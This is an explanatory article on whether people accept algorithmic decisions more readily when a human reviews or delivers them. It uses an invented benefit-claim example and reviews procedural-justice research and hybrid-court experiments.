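# Do People Accept a Machine's Decision More When a Human Delivers It?

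## What acceptance means and what part a human can play

Courts, government agencies, employers and arbitrators increasingly use software to make or draft decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit or a job, or who wins a small dispute. A person usually still signs, explains or announces the decision. Researchers in psychology, law and computer science study whether that person's involvement makes those affected more willing to accept the outcome and, if so, why.

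Acceptance is the willingness to go along with a decision. Researchers measure it by asking people how fair or satisfying a decision was, or by observing whether they comply or appeal. Most of the decisions at issue are adjudications, in which a judge, agency, arbitrator or claims office decides an individual's case under rules. The law is one reason a human stays involved. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) point out in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* that Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation sets out the principle, with several exceptions, that nobody should be subject to a decision based on fully automated processing. They add that governments have a practical reason to care how fair such procedures seem, because people who think a procedure is fair are more likely to regard the authority as legitimate and to obey it.

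### One refused claim, five arrangements

In an invented case, Ruth, a 54-year-old warehouse worker with a damaged spine, applies for a disability benefit. The agency runs her file through a statistical model trained on past claims. The model estimates a 38 percent chance that she meets the legal test. The agency's cut-off is 50 percent, so her claim fails. The agency can handle this result in five ways.

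1. A notice. The agency writes to Ruth that an automated system assessed her claim and refused it. No official has opened the file.
2. A messenger. A caseworker telephones, reads out the result, answers what questions he can and tells her he is sorry. He has no power to change anything.
3. A nominal reviewer. An official signs the letter. On paper she may overturn the refusal, but she has sixty files to clear that morning and gives Ruth's about forty seconds.
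4. A real reviewer. An official with the time, the information and the authority to overturn the refusal spends an hour on the file. She rings Ruth's surgeon about a scan that the model had no field for, and in the end she lets the refusal stand.
5. An official with machine advice. No decision exists until an official makes one. He reads the file, sees the model's 38 percent as one item among others, and refuses the claim himself. Researchers call this a hybrid decision.

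Ruth gets no money in any version, so if she takes one refusal better than another, the outcome cannot be the reason. What Ruth sees and what somebody did with her file vary separately. The nominal reviewer and the real reviewer may send her the same letter, while the notice and the messenger convey the same untouched machine decision in different ways. An experimenter should therefore compare the notice with the messenger to test whether delivery matters. Testing whether it matters that a human really decides requires comparing the nominal reviewer with the real one, and finding some way to let Ruth know the difference.

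That comparison has a problem, because a real reviewer would overturn some refusals across a thousand claims. Real review can help claimants by changing their results as well as how they feel about them, and a study that reports only average satisfaction will mix the two effects.

### Why people who lose care about the procedure

Procedural justice is how fair a decision-making process seems, apart from who wins. MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, traces its study to the work of the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker in the 1970s. They asked American students to imagine various conflicts and ways of settling them, described without words such as "judge" and "lawyer". A strong majority said the fairest was the adversarial procedure, in which an advocate argues each side's case and a third party then decides.

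Thibaut and Walker explained the preference by two kinds of control. Decision control is the power to shape the outcome directly, and process control is the power to influence which evidence and arguments the decider hears. People who bargain keep both. In mediation they keep decision control but give up some process control. In an adversarial trial they keep only process control, and before an inquisitor who both investigates and rules they keep neither. On this account, people want process control because it improves their chance of a good result. Ruth has no decision control in any of the five arrangements. Her process control depends on whether anything she adds to the file can reach a person or machine able to act on it.

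From the late 1980s, the psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler put forward a different, relational explanation. People depend on groups and must let others decide things for them, so they look to procedures for signs of where they stand: whether the authority is neutral, means well, and regards them as full members. On this account, politeness matters in its own right. In the 2007–2008 *Special Issue on Procedural Fairness* of Court Review, the American Judges Association's journal, Tyler sets out a later version with four elements. Voice is the chance to tell one's side before the decision. Neutrality means an unbiased decider who applies the same rules to everyone and is open about how. Respect covers courtesy and regard for a person's rights. Trust is the belief that the decider is sincere, listens, and wants to do right by the people involved. In *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, Tyler groups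 voice and neutrality under fairness of decision making, and respect and trust under fairness of treatment.

Ruth might well see software as neutral, but it is much harder to see how she could credit it with kind intentions. That is the most obvious place where a human could make a difference.

In Tyler's main evidence in Court Review, the perceived fairness of the procedure predicted people's acceptance of a decision more strongly than whether the outcome favoured them. The evidence is a survey of 1,656 people in Oakland and Los Angeles who had recently dealt with the police or the courts, 239 of them with a court. He and his colleagues asked about willing acceptance, as distinct from mere compliance, and estimated how strongly each factor predicted it with the others held constant. The estimates, where 0 means no relation, were 0.68 for the perceived fairness of the procedure, 0.20 for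 the perceived fairness of the outcome, and −0.11 for whether the outcome was favourable. The pattern held for white, Black and Hispanic respondents and for rich and poor.

A survey of this kind cannot establish whether a fair procedure leads people to accept a decision, since people who have accepted a decision may afterwards remember the procedure more favorably. The political scientist James Gibson argued that people judge procedures fair because they already respect the institution. But when Tyler interviewed Chicago residents twice, their early views of how fair the police and courts were predicted their later obedience to the law better than their early obedience predicted their later views. MacCoun concludes that the influence almost surely runs in both directions, which is consistent with the central finding that people obey partly because procedures seem fair to them.

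The most telling evidence about Ruth's messenger comes from a 1990 experiment by Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, which MacCoun describes. The experimenter set students' workload for a task. Some students had no say. Others heard a tentative, demanding target, gave their opinion, and then received an easier one. A third group learned that the target was final, were invited to comment anyway, and heard the same target again in a calm and reassuring tone. Students who spoke before the decision gave the highest fairness ratings, but those who spoke after it, with no chance of changing it, still gave higher ratings than students who had no say. A caseworker who only listens may therefore make the decision seem fairer to Ruth, though the students had a workload at stake and she has lost an income.

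The sources disagree about which element matters most. In Tyler's analysis of how fair the Californians found the procedure, voice (0.55) and neutrality (0.49) had much larger combined direct and indirect influences than trust (0.30) and respect (0.28). *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?* found that courts' popular legitimacy depended most on whether people saw judges as trustworthy and concerned for the public, and less on voice and impartiality. Both may be right, since one analysis was about the fairness of a procedure and the other about the standing of an institution. In the five arrangements, a kind messenger could do much of what a real reviewer does if concern matters most. If voice and neutrality matter more, the human has to be able to use what Ruth tells her, or at least Ruth has to believe she can.

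### Seeming legitimate and being legitimate

Perceived legitimacy is the belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide and ought to be obeyed. Whether the decision-maker has that right is a separate question, which depends on law, accuracy, and whether anyone can correct a mistake. Martin and Waldman (2022) distinguish the two in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* They measured how legitimate people found firms' algorithmic decisions, and they state that they do not seek to defend the use of algorithms for such decisions.

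In their nine surveys, notices and impact statements, two safeguards that policy writers often recommend, did not generally make algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate. An appeal process helped when the outcome was bad, but most of that gain disappeared when the algorithm used an arbitrary or morally dubious factor, such as race or the day of the week.

A decision can seem more or less legitimate than it is. MacCoun tells of a settlement conference at which the lawyers had agreed terms, but the plaintiff's lawyer feared his client would refuse because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, led her into an empty courtroom and sat her in the witness chair. She told her story, which did not change the terms, and then accepted the settlement. Ruth's nominal reviewer could reassure her in the same way, by signing off on a file that nobody has read. Critics call this human-washing.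 The opposite case, which gets less attention, is a real reviewer who spends an hour on the file but sends a form letter. That review makes the decision more legitimate, but Ruth has no way of knowing it took place.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Algorithm aversion is a preference for a human's judgement over an algorithm's even when the algorithm does as well or better. Algorithm appreciation is the reverse. The first term owes its currency to Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, who ran five studies in which participants could earn money from accurate forecasts. In three of them people predicted how well real business-school students had done, from their application files. In the other two they predicted how American states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. Before choosing whose forecasts would set their bonus, a human's or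 a statistical model's, participants had seen the model's results, the human's results, both, or neither. (One study put everybody in the group that saw both.)

The model was better every time, with the human forecasters making 15 to 29 percent more error on the student task and 90 to 97 percent more on the airline task. Yet people who had watched the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, and this held for most of those who had seen it beat the human. In the first study, confidence in the model was about 3.1 on a five-point scale among people who had not seen it work and about 2.6 among those who had. Confidence in the human hardly changed, although the human made larger mistakes.

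In these results, participants with no experience of the model trusted its forecasts more than the human's. Seeing the model err is what put people off. Ruth believes her refusal is a mistake, so by that logic she meets the machine at a bad time, when she already thinks it has erred.

Later experiments had conflicting results. An influential 2019 paper found that people preferred advice from an algorithm to advice from a person, and several research teams have since tried to reconcile the findings. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports one such attempt, by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and six co-authors, who pooled 163 studies with more than 82,000 reactions across 93 kinds of decision. People favoured AI only when they thought it was more capable than a human at the task and that the task did not call for attention to the individual. Fraud detection and sorting large datasets met both conditions,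 but therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis did not. Ruth's claim looks like fraud detection to the agency, but to her it looks more like a diagnosis, which calls for attention to her as an individual.

*Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a second pooled analysis, covers 440 effects from 76,142 people in two decades of consumer experiments. The average effect is −0.21 standard deviations, a small aversion to AI by the usual rule of thumb. The paper finds that this aversion depends heavily on context, changes quickly over time and often results from how researchers study it.

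*Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) tested whether people have a built-in dislike of algorithms. In the first experiment, 211 British adults imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income through either an algorithm or a human expert. Each adviser had a stated profit of 3 or 21 percent and either left the final decision to the participant or took it away. On a seven-point scale from "definitely the expert" to "definitely the algorithm", the average answer was 3.75, not reliably different from the neutral 4. Across three experiments with 841 people, choices depended on how much control and benefit each adviser offered.

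So the evidence no longer suggests that people have a general, automatic dislike of algorithms. People still dislike algorithms under particular conditions, and several of these fit adjudication fairly well, because the case is personal, the person affected has no control, and the result may be bad. But in nearly all of this work, the participants were users and customers who could choose their adviser, whereas the software judges Ruth and she has no choice. A separate line of experiments is closer to her position. It measures the human-AI fairness gap, which is the difference in fairness ratings between the same procedure run by a human and by a machine.

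### How researchers measure acceptance

A finding that people "accept" machine decisions can mean very different things. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a review of 251 studies, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) complain that researchers often use perception, attitude, opinion, acceptance and trust interchangeably. Four measures recur in studies of adjudication, each with its own weakness.

The most common measure of acceptance is a fairness rating, in which respondents mark on a scale how fair a procedure or outcome was. These ratings are inexpensive to collect and sensitive to small differences, and the answers have no consequences for the respondents.

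Satisfaction is a looser measure because it reflects the result as well as how it was reached, so a person can think a decision fair and still be very dissatisfied with it. In workplace studies that MacCoun reviews, the fairness of outcomes better predicted satisfaction with pay, while the fairness of procedures better predicted attitudes to supervisors and the organisation.

Compliance is what people do after the decision, such as paying the fine, keeping to the order or returning the overpayment. In a Californian study by Tyler and Yuen Huo, trust in the authority's motives and fair treatment predicted acceptance of the decision with coefficients of 0.46 and 0.32, but predicted a direct measure of compliance with coefficients of only 0.12 and 0.06. Their explanation is that fear of punishment can make people comply without accepting the decision. The agency can dock Ruth's next payment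 whatever she thinks of its procedure.

The last measure is whether people challenge the decision, by appeal, lawsuit or demand for a new hearing. Procedure is linked to this behaviour. Lind and colleagues pooled civil disputes from nine American states, where federal courts had sent them to arbitration and either side could reject the award and go to trial. Whether people accepted the award was more closely related to how fair they thought the procedure was (0.47) than to the size of the award (0.20). In another study, of 996 people who had lost their jobs, how they were treated when dismissed was the strongest correlate of whether they pursued a wrongful-termination claim, stronger than the money they could expect from a suit.

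Appeal rates are still an imperfect measure of acceptance. Some people don't appeal because they accept the result, but others don't because they are tired, ill, poor or unaware that they can, and disability claimants are often several of these. People who do appeal don't always distrust the process, either. When New Jersey introduced quick, informal arbitration hearings for car-accident suits in the 1980s, officials expected to save time. But litigants liked the hearings, and the share of cases settled privately fell from 92 to 45 percent as people took the chance to tell their story. Similarly, an agency that gives claimants a sympathetic human reviewer could get better fairness ratings and more appeals in the same year.

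### What a vignette experiment can and cannot show

Much of the evidence on human and machine deciders comes from vignette experiments, in which participants read and rate a short invented case after the researcher has varied one detail at random. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach ran one that is close to Ruth's five arrangements. Their participants read about predictive policing, school admissions or the placing of refugees. The decider was a human alone, a human who used a machine's prediction as extra information, a human who mostly just followed the machine, or the machine alone. Participants rated the human with extra information from the machine as the fairest of the four and the machine alone as the least fair.

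In a vignette experiment, chance alone determines who reads which version, so a difference in ratings must come from the detail that changed. Ordinary surveys lack this advantage, and they made up nearly 60 percent of the studies in the review by Biały and colleagues, while survey experiments made up 12.4 percent. A vignette also lets researchers do what no agency could, such as send identical refusals through five channels while keeping everything else the same.

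One weakness of this evidence is that participants only read about decisions and lose nothing themselves. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants did not learn how any particular case came out, so their ratings concern procedures in the abstract and don't show how people react to losing. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that makes a related distinction, between bystanders who evaluate advice and people who have to decide whether to follow it, and uses it to explain conflicting results. Schaap and colleagues cite earlier work in which a stated preference for human advice did not predict whether people used the advice. They also criticise studies that describe the human's expertise in more detail than the algorithm's and then report a preference for the human.

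Another limit of vignettes is that the researcher tells every reader who decided and how, while real claimants often have only a letter with a name at the bottom. If the researcher writes that "the official usually follows the computer", the study measures a reaction that real claimants whose cases get only a nominal review may never have.

The results still have value. MacCoun notes that early laboratory findings on procedural justice drew the same complaints, and that field studies in dozens of settings later confirmed those findings. The evidence on reactions to AI is less reassuring, because effects in *Not all AI is created equal* shrank as studies came closer to real conditions. That is a reason to treat the gap found in a vignette as an upper estimate, and to look for studies of people who had a claim of their own at stake.

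## The view that human involvement restores the sense of fairness

On one view, Ruth's agency can let software do most of the work on her claim and still seem fair, as long as a human has the final say. People who hold this view accept the human-AI fairness gap, which Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022) using invented court cases, but they argue that it closes once a human reviews the machine's recommendation. Some evidence suggests that the review need not even be careful, which would make human involvement an easy remedy.

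### A brief look by a judge

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two online experiments in which 7,651 people evaluated decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Each person read about a randomly assigned court, which was either a robot court with no human oversight, a human court with no algorithm, or a hybrid court in which a human judge received an algorithm's recommendation. The researchers also varied whether the judge's review was thorough or brief.

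The researchers varied the judge's effort in both the human court and the hybrid court. Had they varied it only in the hybrid court, they could not have told whether any dislike of a hybrid court with a hurried judge was an objection to the machine or only to the hurry.

Participants rated the robot court as less fair than the human court, but they rated the hybrid court as highly as the human court, even when the judge gave the case minimal scrutiny. Taken at face value, this means that Ruth's nominal reviewer, who spends forty seconds on the case, could make the refusal seem as fair as an official who spends an hour on it. Chen and colleagues warn that this invites human-washing.

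The experiment found no difference, but it could have missed a very small one. If the 7,651 people were split evenly over the five versions, about 1,500 read each, enough to detect a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation in most attempts. By the usual rule of thumb, a small difference is twice that size. Some of the gap could therefore remain, but it would be minor for the average participant.

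Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, asked 264 people to rate a legal decision and varied only what they learned about who had made it. People who believed an AI judge had decided gave lower ratings for procedural fairness and for interactional fairness, which is how well the decider treats the people involved. People who believed a human and an AI had decided together gave ratings similar to those for a human judge. With fewer than 90 people per version, though, the experiment would usually have missed any difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. It is therefore stronger evidence that people see AI judges as less fair than that involving a human removes the whole difference.

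Two older results reviewed by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also fit this view. In 2018 Ric Simmons found no difference in how fair 600 participants considered bail decisions by judges with and without a computer program's help. In 2021 Rosanne Nagtegaal found that public employees thought humans fairer than algorithms for complex tasks and algorithms fairer for simple ones. They rated a combination of the two in between, and its ratings were not statistically different from those for humans alone.

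### Four degrees of involvement outside the courtroom

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, who later worked on the 2026 experiments, tested the idea in settings without a judge. They recruited 1,598 Americans from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read about one of the four deciders described earlier, in all three settings, and rated the procedure from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair).

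The two mixed versions differed in a few sentences. With high human involvement, the decision would never rest on the algorithm alone, and the official always analysed the case as well. With low involvement, the decision would usually rest on the algorithm alone, and the official analysed the case only sometimes. The official had discretion over the decision in both versions.

| Who decides | Policing | School admissions | Refugee placement | All three |
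|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| Human and machine, high involvement | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Human and machine, low involvement | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Machine alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

Every average is above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so on average participants leaned towards fair even for the machine alone. The differences are also modest. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach report them as r, an effect size for which 0.1 is conventionally small and 0.3 medium. The biggest difference, between high involvement and the machine alone, has an r of 0.155. The gap that a human reviewer is supposed to close, between the human alone and the machine alone, has an r of 0.068.

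The averages over all three settings fit the view well. Low involvement scored 0.05 points below the human alone, a difference that could easily be chance, and reliably above the machine alone. It closed about four-fifths of the gap between the machine alone and the human alone. High involvement scored 0.31 points above the human alone, so participants thought the machine improved the procedure when an official always checked its work.

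The pattern is less clear within the separate settings. In policing, participants rated a police officer deciding alone no higher than a machine, so there was no gap for human involvement to close. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest this was because Americans had lost trust in the police after repeated abuses, including the murder of George Floyd in 2020. In refugee placement, the gap was 0.29 points and only marginally significant.

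School admissions had the only clear gap between human and machine decisions, 0.45 points. Low involvement, in which a human usually followed the machine, closed only about a third of that gap and still scored reliably below the human alone. An admissions board that always did its own analysis scored at least as well as a board with no machine. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach caution that the school decision also differs from the other two because a group makes it.

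People most liked the version in which an official analyses every case, whatever the algorithm predicts. This version saves the agency no staff time and adds the cost of the software. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach acknowledge that this works against the promised efficiency. An agency that brings in a model to clear a backlog will be more interested in low human involvement, which had mixed results in these data.

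### Where the two sets of experiments disagree

Both teams found that the machine alone scored lowest overall and that, on average, a human who did little scored about as well as a human working without a machine. Their results differ on whether more effort from the human raises the score. In the 2023 study, the official who always did an analysis scored 0.36 points higher than the one who usually did not, a highly significant difference. In the 2026 study, the thoroughness of the judge's review hardly affected participants' responses.

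The most likely reason is the wording. A judge who reviews cases briefly still looks at every one. The low-involvement official in the 2023 vignette looks at some cases and lets the algorithm decide the rest, so readers can infer that most applicants get no human analysis. People may forgive a brief review more easily than no review. Ruth's nominal reviewer opens each file for forty seconds, which is closer to what the judge does. If the agency told Ruth that its officials usually go along with the computer, her position would be closer to the school applicant's.

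The human-only comparison also differs. In the 2023 design, the human working without an algorithm always made an in-depth analysis, so the low-involvement version both added the algorithm and removed most of the effort. A lower score in school admissions could reflect either change. The 2026 design avoids this problem by including a human judge who does a brief review without an algorithm.

Who makes the decision may matter too. Readers who know that a judge decided a case may assume that the judge exercised judgment, but they may not assume the same of a police officer or an immigration official. Neither experiment can test this, because each studied only one kind of decision-maker. If it is right, the reassuring result for sentencing and bail would carry over poorly to decisions made in a benefits office.

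### What the human adds

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's machine-alone version still involved people. In the policing story, an officer collected the information and ran the algorithm but could not override its decision. In the school story, the admissions board interviewed the applicant before the algorithm accepted or rejected her. Even though she could talk to people, participants gave this version the lowest rating for school admissions. The low-involvement version kept the interview and the algorithm, and added an official who occasionally did an analysis and could disagree with the algorithm.

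This is some evidence that authority over the outcome matters as well as human contact, though those two versions differed by only 0.16 points in the school setting. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach did not test a version without any humans, so their data cannot show how much human contact matters by itself.

People might also want a human involved because they expect fewer mistakes. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked participants to rate each procedure's accuracy, again on a seven-point scale. High human involvement scored 5.20, low involvement 5.01, the human alone 4.90 and the machine alone 4.83. The last two scores are statistically indistinguishable, so participants rated the machine as less fair than the human alone without thinking it less accurate.

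They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate belief. Expected accuracy explained a considerable share of the advantage of high human involvement over the human alone, but it did not significantly explain the machine's disadvantage against the human alone. People seem to like giving a human official a machine partly because they expect better predictions, but they seem to like giving a machine a human overseer for some reason that has little to do with predictions.

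One weakness of this analysis is that every participant answered the fairness question first and the accuracy question straight afterwards. Someone who had just called a procedure fair may have called it accurate to be consistent, so the link between fairness and accuracy may be partly an effect of question order. This matters less for the machine-alone result, where the two answers differed.

*Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* independently supports that result. Respondents repeatedly chose between a human and an algorithm whose performance figures came from the same range, so neither had an advantage on average. They picked the human 7.6 percentage points more often for decisions about crime and 4.3 points more often for decisions about loans. Both differences are highly statistically significant but small, and respondents still often chose the algorithm.

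People may want little more than a human decision-maker. In one experiment, participants played "Employee 2" in a simulated organisation, and a fake progress bar led them to think that the system was connecting them. Their leader then settled a moral dilemma about which company to accept as a sponsor. The leader was an algorithm, a human, or a human whom the researchers described as humble. Participants with the algorithmic leader thought the decision less fair, less trustworthy and less legitimate, and were less willing to accept it. Participants reacted no differently to the humble human than to the human with no stated virtues.

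This experiment measured acceptance directly, whereas most of the others measured only fairness. It also placed participants inside the organisation that the decision affected, though the stakes were slight. Participants' lower opinion of the decision statistically accounted for their lower willingness to go along with it, a link that anyone who infers acceptance from fairness ratings has to assume. The sample was small, just under the 176 people the researchers wanted, so the lack of any benefit from humility is weak evidence that humility doesn't help. No participant had a human leader who consulted an algorithm, so the argument that hybrid decisions raise acceptance combines two findings from different experiments, that hybrids restore fairness ratings and that fairness goes with acceptance.

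### Which part of the work the machine does

When a human makes the final decision, the machine might still find the relevant law, estimate a probability, recommend a result or write the judgment. People may not feel the same about all of these.

Research is the least contentious task to give a machine. In *The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots?*, Flanagan, Almeida and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,246 Kenyans, representative of the country by age, gender and region. Kenya's courts have a backlog of about half a million cases, and its judicial authorities have said they are open to new technology. Each participant read four short cases in English or Swahili. In one, a rule forbids riding a bodaboda, a motorcycle or bicycle taxi, in a shopping mall. Martin rides his into a mall to stop a violent attack, and the authorities charge him. The court decides whether he broke the rule, guided by research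 from either a human legal researcher or "a special computer program".

Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that the court's decision was legitimate. The average was 3.51 with the human researcher and 3.49 with the program. Flanagan and colleagues calculated that the data were about 25 times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one, which is stronger evidence than just failing to find an effect. Participants evidently read the cases, because they rated rulings that followed a rule's purpose as more legitimate (3.59) than rulings that followed its literal text (3.40). They rated the court that used the program lower in only one of the four cases, about sleeping in a train station, and the difference was 0.12 points.

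The Kenyan result broadens evidence that otherwise relies heavily on American participants. It is less useful for testing the claim that a human closes the gap, because no participant read about a machine that decided by itself, and Kenyans may not have objected to a machine judge in the first place. The program also did only research, which courts have long delegated to clerks, and the phrase "special computer program" could have made readers think of a search tool more than of an AI that reasons about law.

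A 2021 survey in Lithuania asked 269 people what level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, at each of four stages of judging would best ensure a fair verdict. The stages were gathering information, analysing it, choosing the outcome, and carrying out the decision, for instance by writing the verdict. About 40 percent chose an intermediate level for gathering information, compared with 17 to 21 percent for each of the other stages, where a low level was the most common answer. Respondents in legal professions wanted less automation in carrying out the decision than others did.

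These answers suggest that Ruth would mind least if software assembled her medical records and would mind more if it produced the 38 percent. The researchers recruited people through a legal news site, Facebook groups and personal contacts, so the percentages do not describe Lithuanians in general. But the difference between gathering information and everything else is probably too large to depend on exactly who answered.

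The Lithuanian answers seem to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that fairness ratings did not fall when an algorithm recommended an outcome in a hybrid court. The form of the question may explain the difference. The Lithuanians compared several levels of automation and chose the best, while each American rated the fairness of a single arrangement. People can prefer less automation and still think a hybrid court is fair enough. An agency would probably learn about this preference if it let claimants choose between procedures, but would probably hear few complaints if it offered only one.

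### Race and politics

Chen and colleagues found that the hybrid court closed the gap completely among White participants and among conservatives, including White liberals and Black conservatives. It closed the gap only partly among Black liberals, who still rated a human judge with an algorithm as less fair than a human judge without one.

The researchers' summaries of their talks report differences between Black and White participants. Langenbach's summary of his September 2025 talk on the first experiment, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (Tinbergen Institute, 2025), reported a significantly smaller fairness gap among Black participants than among White participants. Hermstrüwer's summary of both experiments, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (University of Hong Kong, 2026), reported that Black participants rated the hybrid courts as less fair than White participants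 did.

Distrust of human judges would explain the smaller gap, because someone who expects little from a human judge loses little when a machine takes over. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found the same pattern in policing, and they cite an experiment by Susan Miller and Lael Keiser in which Black participants preferred automated red-light cameras to a police officer when a picture suggested that the police department employed too few Black officers.

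But distrust of judges would lower the ratings of both human and hybrid courts, so it cannot explain why Black liberals rate hybrid courts below human ones. They must also object to the algorithm or to the combination. Objecting to the algorithm would be understandable after the public anger over racial bias in COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. As for the combination, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite work by Ben Green and Yiling Chen on pretrial bail, in which people who saw an algorithm's recommendation were more likely to depart from it in ways that disadvantaged Black defendants and advantaged white ones. On that evidence, a defendant would be right to see a human reviewer as a possible second source of bias.

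In the 2023 data, by contrast, Black participants gave higher fairness ratings than others on average and thought the procedures more accurate (5.65 against 4.75). They also expected more accuracy than others did from the machine alone. Republicans gave higher fairness ratings than Democrats, and people who identified with neither party gave lower ones. But these ratings are averaged over all four kinds of decider, so they show which groups give higher ratings overall, not which groups change their ratings when a human gets involved, which is the subject of the 2026 finding. The 2023 settings also didn't include a court.

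A court that tested a hybrid procedure on a general sample of Americans could easily miss the people who still have doubts, because the average would mostly reflect those for whom human involvement closes the fairness gap. The doubters might be a small share of the sample but a larger share of the people who come before the court.

### Onlookers and people with a case

None of the people who rated these hybrid procedures was waiting for a real decision. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach tried to address this by also asking participants whether they would want the procedure in a case that concerned them personally and whether they would want it for the general public, and the answers did not seem to differ. They also cite earlier research in which similar vignette studies predicted real behaviour well. Neither is quite enough, because imagining oneself as an applicant in vignettes that took eight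 minutes on average is not much like being refused.

In the Lithuanian survey, 143 respondents had been to court in some role, and their answers were much like those of people who had not. However, most had gone as witnesses, lawyers or observers. Only 24 had been litigants, and four had been criminal defendants.

The 2023 ratings also come from people who had not lost anything themselves, and a person who has just lost has a motive to look for faults in the process. Forty seconds of review may seem reasonable to a neutral reader but insulting to Ruth. Relying on onlookers is therefore most likely to exaggerate the finding that minimal scrutiny is enough. If the gap is also smaller in real life than in vignettes, an agency could find that there is less unfairness to repair and that a token reviewer repairs less of it.

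Each participant in the American experiments on hybrid decisions also saw only one kind of decider. This is good practice because it keeps people from guessing what the researcher is after, but it leaves them with nothing to compare the decision to. A participant who reads that a judge conducted a brief review may not know whether judges usually take ten minutes or two days. Real claimants often can compare, because they know about a friend's case, have made a claim before or have a lawyer. If Ruth's neighbour got an hour and a telephone call, Ruth will know that forty seconds is short.

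Every reader of a hybrid version knew that an algorithm was involved and roughly how much work the human did. The result is more impressive in one respect, because participants accepted the arrangement knowing its weaknesses. But the experiments don't show how a claimant who knew none of this would respond if she found out later that the review was poor.

Some evidence on behaviour comes from a different kind of human involvement. In *Putting a human in the loop*, participants chose whether to get recommendations from a human or an algorithm, after learning that the two were equally accurate on average. They chose the algorithm 66 percent of the time when they could not change its recommendation. When they could adjust it, the share rose by seven percentage points, although the adjustments made the decisions less accurate. These participants had control themselves, whereas Ruth has to trust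 a reviewer to use it on her behalf.

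## The view that reasons and hearings matter more than who decides

Ruth might not need a reviewer if the software heard her side and told her why she lost. On this view, claimants mainly want a fair procedure, and a machine can provide one. Supporters accept that people rate a machine as less fair than a human when nothing else differs. They argue that an agency can make up the difference by giving claimants a hearing, or a clearer decision, that an official would not have given them. Chen and colleagues call this algorithmic offsetting in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*.

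The legal philosopher Lon Fuller wrote in 1978 that adjudication gives the people affected a special way to take part, by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments. On this account, it matters who decides, because if a machine cannot respond to reasons, a hearing before it is a sham. But Clifford Nass and other psychologists found that people apply social rules to computers even though they know the rules make no sense there. For example, people rate a computer more gently when the computer asks for the rating than when a person does. Claimants may therefore value a hearing before a machine even if they doubt that it understands them.

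### The robot court experiments

In September 2020, Chen and colleagues recruited 1,710 Americans, matched to the national population by age, gender, race and politics. Each read one of three stories in which a decision goes against a 25-year-old named John Smith. In the first, an arbitration denies him a $2,500 refund for a camera that he says arrived with a smudged lens. In the second, police find four pounds of marijuana in his car, and he is kept in jail until his trial. In the third, he robs a bank and waves a gun at a teller, who has a heart attack and dies. He pleads guilty to manslaughter and gets the maximum sentence of 15 years.

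The researchers randomly varied three other details. The decider was a human or an algorithm, and the story described both as highly competent. John either had a hearing or did not. At a hearing before the algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions. The decision was either interpretable, meaning anyone could trace it through a flowchart and see how much each factor counted, or too complex to describe simply. Interpretability here refers only to the reasoning, and John did not receive a letter of reasons.

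Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the procedure was fair. The algorithm scored 0.47 points lower than the human on average. A hearing added 0.30 points and an interpretable decision 0.31. The gap between human and algorithm was 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the sentence. Chen and colleagues concluded that the gap does not grow with the stakes or with the need for moral judgement, because the differences between the three stories were not statistically significant. The study was too small to settle that, since its results are compatible with a sentencing gap anywhere from 0.25 points smaller to 0.65 points larger than the refund gap.

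The second study, in March 2021, gave 5,086 people only the bail story, to test whether hearings and interpretability help a human judge more than an AI judge. The gap was 0.58 points, about a third of a standard deviation.

| Bail story | Human judge | AI judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 | 0.52 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 | 0.65 |
| Decision not interpretable | 4.60 | 4.06 | 0.54 |
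| Decision interpretable | 4.94 | 4.32 | 0.62 |

This gap is more than twice the 0.25 points that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found. One likely reason is that John always lost, whereas their participants did not learn any outcomes.

The hearing raised the AI judge's ratings, so participants saw some point in speaking to a machine. In both studies, though, it raised them less than it raised the human judge's, by 0.34 points in the first and 0.13 in the second. Neither difference is statistically significant alone. Their precision-weighted average is about 0.17 points, on the border of significance. Roughly a fifth of participants misremembered whether John had a hearing, so the true effect of a hearing is probably somewhat larger for both kinds of judge.

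An AI judge that held a hearing and gave an interpretable decision scored about the same as a human judge who did neither, with no statistically significant difference. This supports the view that the two features can offset an AI judge's lower scores. If the benefits of the features simply add up, these two judges both scored about 4.4, while a human judge with both features scored about 5.1 and an AI judge with neither scored about 3.9.

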